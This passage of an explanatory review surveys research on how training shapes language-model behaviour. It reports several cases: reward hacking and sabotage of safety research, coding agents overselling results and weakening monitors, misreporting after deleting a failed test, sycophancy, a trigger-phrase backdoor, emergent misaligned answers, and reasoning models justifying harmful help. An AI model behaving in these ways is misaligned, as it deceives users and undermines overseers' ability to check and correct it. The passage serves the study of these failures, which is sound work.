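In the arithmetic game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game involves almost no mathematical knowledge, yet learning to reason about it improved the model's performance in coding and science. The researchers think the model learned general habits such as breaking a problem down, checking a result and going back after a mistake.

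Whether such habits carry over depends on the base model. After training on the checked mathematics answers, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion-parameter versions improved less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse, while still writing very long answers. Size was not the only factor, since InternLM2.5-20B is larger than these Qwen3 models but started out weaker at reasoning, and the arithmetic game raised its mathematics score only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Training it on the checked mathematics answers lowered its instruction-following score from 51.1% to 46.9%, even after eight epochs.

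#### A cost in safety

The training that improved reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. The base models often refused briefly. After SFT on long reasoning, they tended to start with a warning, justify helping (for example, "for educational purposes") and then supply the harmful details. A program found such justifications in 67.3% of the trained Qwen model's responses to harmful requests, compared with 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% for the model trained on the same answers without the reasoning.

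None of the training problems concerned harmful requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals. The average score on the reasoning tests would have shown only improvement.

### What changes inside the model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference in the models' internal activity. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using either SFT on a teacher's worked solutions or reinforcement learning on final answers. They then used a sparse crosscoder, which describes two or more models with a single list of features (recurring patterns of internal activity) and measures how strongly each model uses each feature.

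The base and trained models shared most features. But SFT created many features that were nearly unique to the trained model and removed a considerable number of old ones, while reinforcement learning did little of either. The new SFT features appeared early in training and mostly stayed, whereas the most distinctive features under reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end.

The team then took questions outside mathematics that the reinforcement learning model got right and the base model got wrong. On these questions, 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger were more active in the trained version than in the base version in all five tests. Switching these features off made the trained models get 14% to 46% of the questions wrong. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the wrong answers.

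This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and watched the results. However, they had chosen questions that the trained model always got right and the base model always got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. On a question with four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to another option will be right a third of the time. Several of the improvements are about that size, so they may be partly due to chance.

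The test scores also suggest a simpler explanation for part of the transfer, which is that mathematics training may have taught the smaller model to give a usable answer without adding any common sense. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, the smaller base model scored 20.1%, about what guessing would give, and reinforcement learning raised this to 50.5%. The larger base model scored 77.6% before reinforcement learning and 76.1% after it. SFT lowered the larger model's score to 30.1%.

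Shi's SFT models copied the reasoning of a teacher model, and the team compared five snapshots per method, taken a fifth of an epoch apart. The features may therefore reflect the teacher's style and an early stage of training as much as anything inherent in SFT.

### Objective, data and training length

A comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning combines at least three differences: what the training objective rewards, who wrote the answers, and how long training lasts. Considered separately, these differences don't all have effects in the same direction.

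The objectives are more alike than they look. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set out an identity that turns SFT into a special case of reinforcement learning. If y* is the supplied answer, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

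The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which training moves the parameters, and **1**{y = y*} is 1 if the model's answer is y* and 0 otherwise. SFT thus acts like reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π for the supplied answer and 0 for any other. It pushes hardest towards the answers that the model was least likely to give, because an answer with a probability of 0.5 has a reward of 2, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a reward of 1,000.

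It therefore matters who wrote the training data. Few of the model's own answers are very unlikely under the model, so the pushes are mild, but some will be extreme if a person or another model wrote the answers. The four-way experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports this, since SFT on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. The lead that on-policy distillation had over SFT on the same specialists' answers also fits this explanation. Theoretical comparisons can mix up the two factors too. In a review of this research, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that one analysis used only new data for the supervised objective but a mixture that included old behaviour for the other objective.

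The difficulty of the training examples is a related factor. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all of the model's attempts fail, whereas SFT trains on the supplied answer anyway. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested the effect on image classifiers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary photographs and tested it on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Training on photographs that the model got wrong in all eight attempts lowered its score on the artistic pictures from 57.3% to 43.3%, while training on those it sometimes got right raised the score to 58.7%. The two versions did equally well on new ordinary photographs. When the team removed the hardest examples, SFT generalised better than GRPO.

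Training length matters most when judging claims that SFT can't generalise. Ren's team also ran GRPO on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates as SFT. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. The team doesn't conclude that SFT is better, because the two runs used different amounts of computing and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. But the result rules out a general law that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. The evidence that on-policy training preserves old abilities is stronger, and the results from longer SFT don't contradict it, because Ren's team started from base models and mainly tested what they could gain.

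It is less clear how much of this applies to RLHF, because the studies by Chu, Huan, Shenfeld, Ren, Shi, Lu and their colleagues all used rewards that a program could check. RLHF is also on-policy, so it should cause little forgetting, yet InstructGPT still showed an alignment tax. One possible reason is that a reward of 1 or 0 stops changing the model once its answers are correct, whereas a reward model can nearly always score some answer a little higher. Training with a reward model could therefore move the assistant much further from its starting point, even though each step uses the assistant's own answers.

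## Experiments on how trained character spreads

Fine-tuning changes a model's skills, and it can also make the model more or less honest, careful and open to correction. Experiments since 2025 have shown that such traits can spread to situations very unlike the training examples, and the first widely noticed case was harmful.

### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had picked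 these eight questions themselves, and the rate was much lower on a wider set. The effect was also weaker in an open Qwen coding model. The version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The two insecure datasets taught the model to write the same code but differed in the apparent reason for writing it, so the code alone can't explain the difference in results. An assistant that slips a flaw into someone's program is deceiving that person, while one that supplies flawed code for a lesson is being helpful. This fits the persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about the assistant's character.

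In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The resulting model misbehaved on unrelated questions that included the phrase, but hardly ever on those without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic or hostile characters, and found that strengthening them made the model misbehave across many kinds of task. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage. In a follow-up, Tom Dupré la Tour found other patterns, linked to explaining things and giving advice as an assistant, that became weaker when a model learned to give bad advice. Strengthening them again could restore good behaviour. Because the researchers changed the internal activity directly,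 these results are evidence that the patterns help cause the behaviour, though other causes may contribute.

### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

Betley's team chose harmful training data on purpose. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something similar could arise from reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The team gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in documents added to its training, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

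RLHF on ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable, worked better. The model still cheated but became much less misaligned elsewhere. As in the security-class experiment, the same behaviour no longer implied a dishonest assistant.

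The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reproduced both ways of telling the model about cheating, through the prompt and through documents. UK AISI's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found misalignment without using Anthropic's private training tasks, including in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Using the prompt to tell models about cheating led to the most extreme individual examples of misalignment, but some runs that used documents had higher overall rates.

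### Training on good behaviour

If bad character can spread from narrow training, good character might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write conversations across 12 subject areas that would put each trait under pressure. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. A good answer avoids the update or limits it to a few robots on their chargers, with a way to reverse it. Each conversation came with criteria like these for scoring the response.

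The conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, with the rest coming from OpenAI's usual material. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the usual material. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

The team then ran both models on 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking, sycophancy and medical advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and 30 of those improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on three tests, which the paper doesn't name. Its average lead over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

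In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Its score for not cheating on coding tasks that couldn't be completed honestly rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its 3.7-point lead on a general test of misalignment could easily be due to chance. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health tests.

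In another experiment, the team kept the mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten tests, while rewarding the traits had improved results on seven. As with the insecure code, the subject of the examples mattered less than what they encouraged.

#### What did not improve

Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. Refusing can be the right response to a harmful request, but it is a much simpler skill than judging what to do, so Jagadeesh's team also compared the scores on cases where neither model refused. The table shows a selection of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

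| Test | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Change in score when neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Harmful mental health answers | 2.4% | 3.3% | +0.089 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Health questions | 4.7% | 8.4% | +0.018 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
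| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

The paper reports that scores still improved on 19 of 20 tests in this comparison, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. Almost none of the gain remained for scheming and deception in written reasoning.

A separate experiment on how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour also conflicts with the large improvement on impossible coding tasks. In that experiment, the cheating rate on such tasks was 49.7% for the baseline and 47.3% for the trait-trained model.

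Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies a lead of about 11.5 points on the remaining tests. The lead may have been larger on artificial prompts because the model behaved better when it recognised a test, or because those prompts left more room for improvement.

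The training caused no visible loss of capability. Scores rose by 4.7 points on a science test and 7.1 points on a software engineering test, and small gains in mathematics and instruction following were within the margin of error.

Good behaviour also became harder to undo. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score for general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

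### Practising for the test and learning the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of improving a model's conduct. Their test gave older Claude models fictional dilemmas where the models could choose to do something seriously wrong. Training on similar cases lowered the rate of misconduct on the test but did not improve results in separate automated audits. The team considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

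Training on other material, which looked very different from the test, had wider effects. In one dataset, Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Training on these conversations cut Claude's own misconduct on the test to about zero, even though the decisions in the training data were always the users' to make. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) also helped, as did fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. Examples of good behaviour alone were often not enough. The best results came from teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others, or from training it on richer descriptions of its character.

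But training aimed at benchmarks can also improve behavior outside them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. Having to do well on several benchmarks at once may have discouraged fixes that suited only one.

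Anthropic's recent assessment is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, since an average gain of nine points can leave behaviour in many situations unchanged. People also apply different standards to good and bad character. A few alarming answers to unrelated questions are enough to show that misalignment has spread, whereas honesty has to hold in nearly every situation before anyone can rely on it.

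### Behaving well because of the grader

A model may also give good answers in training for a reason that won't apply elsewhere. One such reason is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A simple game-playing agent can reward-hack by stumbling on a way to score points without completing the game, even though it has no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model, on the other hand, may notice that it could write the expected test results directly into its code, predict that the grader would catch this, and solve the problem properly instead. It might still cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

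A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on artificial news articles, textbooks and papers that stated a false claim, such as that graders reward one of two ways of writing a loop in Python. Putting the claim in the prompt would have worked less well, because capable models often recognise such claims as a test.

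A model that switches to the rewarded style might simply have concluded that users like it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards feature f and that the developer prefers the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

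Here rate_f is how often a copy's code shows feature f. G stands for the grader and D for the developer, and each subscript shows that party's preference, either f or the alternative, ¬f. A positive gap means the model's code follows the grader's preference over the developer's.

The team applied this method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The model was therefore not just becoming more obedient to any authority the documents described.

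A more serious test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
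| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its original level, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two resulting rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that others had deliberately trained to cheat. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose far less in Kimi K2.5, where the training had produced a weaker tendency to cheat.

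The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so their results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. In the discussion of *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the forum version of the study, a reader suggested that safety training might shift a model back towards its developer. But the reader also pointed out that gpt-oss-120b, which had been through safety training, already leaned towards the grader before anyone trained it to cheat. The reader also quoted Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that Claude was aware of a grader, Claude mainly changed its habits of style and presentation, and misconduct did not rise sharply. This suggests that Claude's good behaviour did not depend mainly on expecting a grader.

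*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The result is weak evidence against the original finding, because the study was a course project on one model family and Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much less extensive than o3's. But it suggests that RLVR does not always make a model a reward-seeker.

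Olmo did become more likely to say that it was being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only by about three weeks of RLVR, and the version with more training said this about twice as often. A model can apparently become more aware of tests without its behaviour depending more on what it believes graders want, although separate studies measured the two.

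### What makes training spread

Training on a narrow subject can change how a model behaves well outside it, as happened with both insecure code and health conversations. The experiments suggest that how far the effects spread depends on what the examples imply about why the assistant acts as it does. Insecure code had little wider effect when it was for a class, and cheating had much less when the prompt allowed it. Even with the same conversations, rewarding good character produced improvements that rewarding general helpfulness did not. Kutasov's team got wider effects by teaching the model reasons for its behavior. But if all the examples resemble one test, a model can satisfy them with a rule that covers only that kind of situation.

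This explanation is incomplete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites later work in which inoculation prompting still had unwanted side effects. The training method also matters. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, the choice of layers affected the spread of unsafe advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a little SFT may bring out a character only superficially, while reinforcement learning establishes it more firmly, but they have not tested this directly.

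Reward-seeking is a particular problem because more varied training may not remove it. A model that correctly predicts what each new grader will score highly gets the same reward as a model with good intentions, so training does not favour one over the other. Correcting a reward-seeking model's mistakes may only teach it more about what graders reward.

Researchers have had some success predicting these effects, as Mukherjee's team did with sycophancy. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used a preference dataset to predict how DPO would change the values of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant, without running the training. They compared differences in the model's internal activity on the dataset with patterns that represent each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean the same order. They also found that safety-related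 values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO, so testing only after SFT would have missed the later weakening.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) measures which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Knowing these pressures could help developers deal with the cause of a bad trait, but it is not enough to predict how the finished model will behave in a new setting.

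Developers still seem to learn how training spreads in the strongest models mostly by testing them. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the wide effect of health training initially surprised them, even though OpenAI had already seen bad health data cause broad misalignment. They also compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests to see whether results on some tests could predict results on others. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is above chance but so weak that a model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another. They also predicted how the models would rank on each test from the pattern common to the other tests, and the average correlation between the predicted and real rankings was 0.288.

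## What deployed assistants have shown

Before a release, developers can test only for problems they have thought of, but the public then uses the assistant in many ways they did not anticipate. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Records of such use show what people want from an assistant and how it sometimes behaves in ways that no test had measured.

### What people ask for

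For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories. The team also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear by itself. They checked the sorting against human judgments on a public set of conversations.

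| Topic | July 2024 | A year later | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, workout plans |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | Editing, emails, translation |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | Programming, calculations |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | Creating or analysing a picture |

Most messages to ChatGPT fell under three broad topics, but each topic covered very different work. Tutoring alone made up about 10% of all messages. In two thirds of the writing requests, users wanted ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, whereas nearly half of the prompts that OpenAI sorted for InstructGPT were requests for new text.

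Even the rare categories include many messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages and data analysis for 0.4%. At a total of 18 billion messages a week, that would be roughly 340 million and 70 million messages a week.

The share of messages related to paid work fell from 47% to 27% in a year, mainly because existing users changed what they asked for. Technical help may have declined because programmers moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT. The sample covers only personal ChatGPT accounts, so it misses those tools, along with business and education accounts. It also leaves out users who were under 18, weren't logged in or had opted out of sharing messages for training.

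Claude's users ask for a different mix of tasks, which Anthropic tracks in its Economic Index reports. For the January 2026 report, the company had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). Coding was the largest use of the Claude.ai website in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In the ChatGPT sample, programming made up 4.2% of messages. The companies sort and count conversations differently, but Chatterji and colleagues also attribute part of such gaps to differences between the two products' users.

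The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 24% of its traffic in November 2025 and 19% three months later, so about four fifths of use was for other tasks. Anthropic (2026) found that over the same period, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some of this shift was due to winter holidays, and some to new users who came for casual purposes.

In the June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. The data came from ordinary chat and from Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m.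 On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

These studies describe what people asked for, not how well the assistants handled the requests. For example, an assistant may have given thousands of people the same wrong tax advice without any change in the usage figures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, its tests missed that the new version was markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

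OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says OpenAI wanted the update to make the model's personality more intuitive but relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the release decision in more detail.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

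The update went through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
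| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of its release checks. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers rather than the testers' vague unease.

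The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed, because one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating that OpenAI had added to the reward. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their ratings will make the model more agreeable, and this will look like an improvement in a trial that uses the same ratings. Including more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

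OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions sent with every request, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and said problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. OpenAI had already said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

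The company also admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said had been less common a year earlier. Sycophancy does more harm in such advice than in a task like reformatting a table. An assistant can therefore become riskier as its use changes, even if the model stays the same.

### Why feedback can reward agreement

According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models may exploit evaluators' quirks to make answers look better without improving them. This is a form of over-optimisation. The experiments by Bai's and Wen's teams had already shown how easily raters miss errors.

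User ratings add another difficulty because people usually rate an answer before they can find out whether it was good advice. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic yes, and if they later run out of money, that rating will already be in the training data.

A small example shows how adding such a signal can change a model's behaviour. Suppose the total reward combines the developer's main reward with one based on user ratings:

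$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

The weight w is the share that user ratings get. Let the main reward be 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, and let the user reward be 0.2 and 0.9. (OpenAI has not published its real weights or scores, so these numbers are invented.)

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
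| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The two answers score equally when w is about 0.36. Training favours the honest answer below that value and the flattering one above it, so a modest change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Adding a second signal that slightly favours agreement could have the same effect as giving more weight to the first. This may be how several changes that each looked harmless caused trouble together.

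User ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings measure approval, so the developer needs other signals to tell whether the user had good reason to approve.

Sycophancy was still a problem in 2026. Neither Chen, Wen and Kirchner nor Jagadeesh's team at OpenAI reported eliminating it.

### A verbal habit from one personality

A much less serious case is better evidence of how a reward for one kind of answer can affect others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. No test score had fallen. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and when OpenAI checked for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions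 of goblins asked the company to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check.

The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

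The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI also looked at the training, where it had used a separate reward to encourage the Nerdy style. When the company compared answers to the same problems, it found that this reward had an unintended tendency to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. Rewarding a behaviour under one condition therefore does not reliably confine it to that condition, even though the misbehaviour in Betley's experiment was largely confined to prompts with the trigger phrase.

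OpenAI suspects that later training spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as SFT examples, so a tic that reinforcement learning has made more common can enter the next set of examples and become more common still. Many of the SFT examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins or gremlins, and the company also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

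Readers can easily spot the word "goblin", and software can count it. A tendency to sound slightly too certain or agree slightly too often could spread through the same process and be much harder to notice.

### When the assistant acts

In chat, a person usually reads an answer before anything happens, but an agent uses software tools to carry out a task and may take many steps before anyone looks. Anthropic rated how much Claude was left to decide in each setting, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt from the user.

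The user who sends one prompt has fewer chances to correct a mistake, and the assistant meets obstacles that are rare in chat, such as access limits and forms on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes took actions it should not have in such situations, including on websites run by US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact. The cases show that an assistant can behave in agentic work in ways that testing its conversation could not reveal, though not how often this happens. MacDiarmid's experiment had already produced a model that behaved differently in chat and in agentic work.

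Tests can also make agents look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests used long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

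The proposed explanation is that a model's guess about the purpose of a test affects what it does. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved its score substantially in opposite directions. Because this result comes from changing the prompt, it is stronger evidence than the correlation between wrong guesses and larger gaps. The size of the gap also depends on how closely the real situations matched the tests, which is hard to guarantee.

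### Counting failures in real use

Studies of real sessions avoid much of this problem because the tasks are not tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an AI judge to look for two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public dataset and the rest from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The first, "overselling", meant claiming more success than the work justified. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. The second, "monitor evasion", meant weakening checks on the agent's work without permission.

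| Severe cases | Public dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Programmers now run so many sessions that even a 2% rate means many incidents. But the rates in the two collections differ too much to treat either as the rate for coding agents in general. The study's data also cannot be used to rank the models reliably, because each handled a different, non-random set of tasks.

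These counts also include only severe cases that the judge could recognise from the transcript. Zhang took particular care to avoid false accusations, so the judge may have missed some real cases. It could also have missed an agent's false claim if nothing in the transcript contradicted it.

User feedback has a similar limitation, because users can report only the errors they notice. Even if they report every error they notice, a complaint rate of 1% could mean that 1% of answers are wrong and users notice all the errors, or that 10% are wrong and users notice one in ten. Chatterji and colleagues found that users were more satisfied with answers to questions than with the output of tasks such as drafting or coding. The answers may have been better, but a false statement is also easier to overlook than a program that doesn't run. To find the true error rate, someone would have to check a sample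 of answers independently, including those that users liked.

Usage records are also weak evidence of what caused a behavior. OpenAI knew where to look because mentions of goblins were concentrated in one personality, but it had to compare answers and scores from training to find the reward responsible. In the sycophancy case, the company had changed several things at once, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes repeating the training with only the suspected reward removed.

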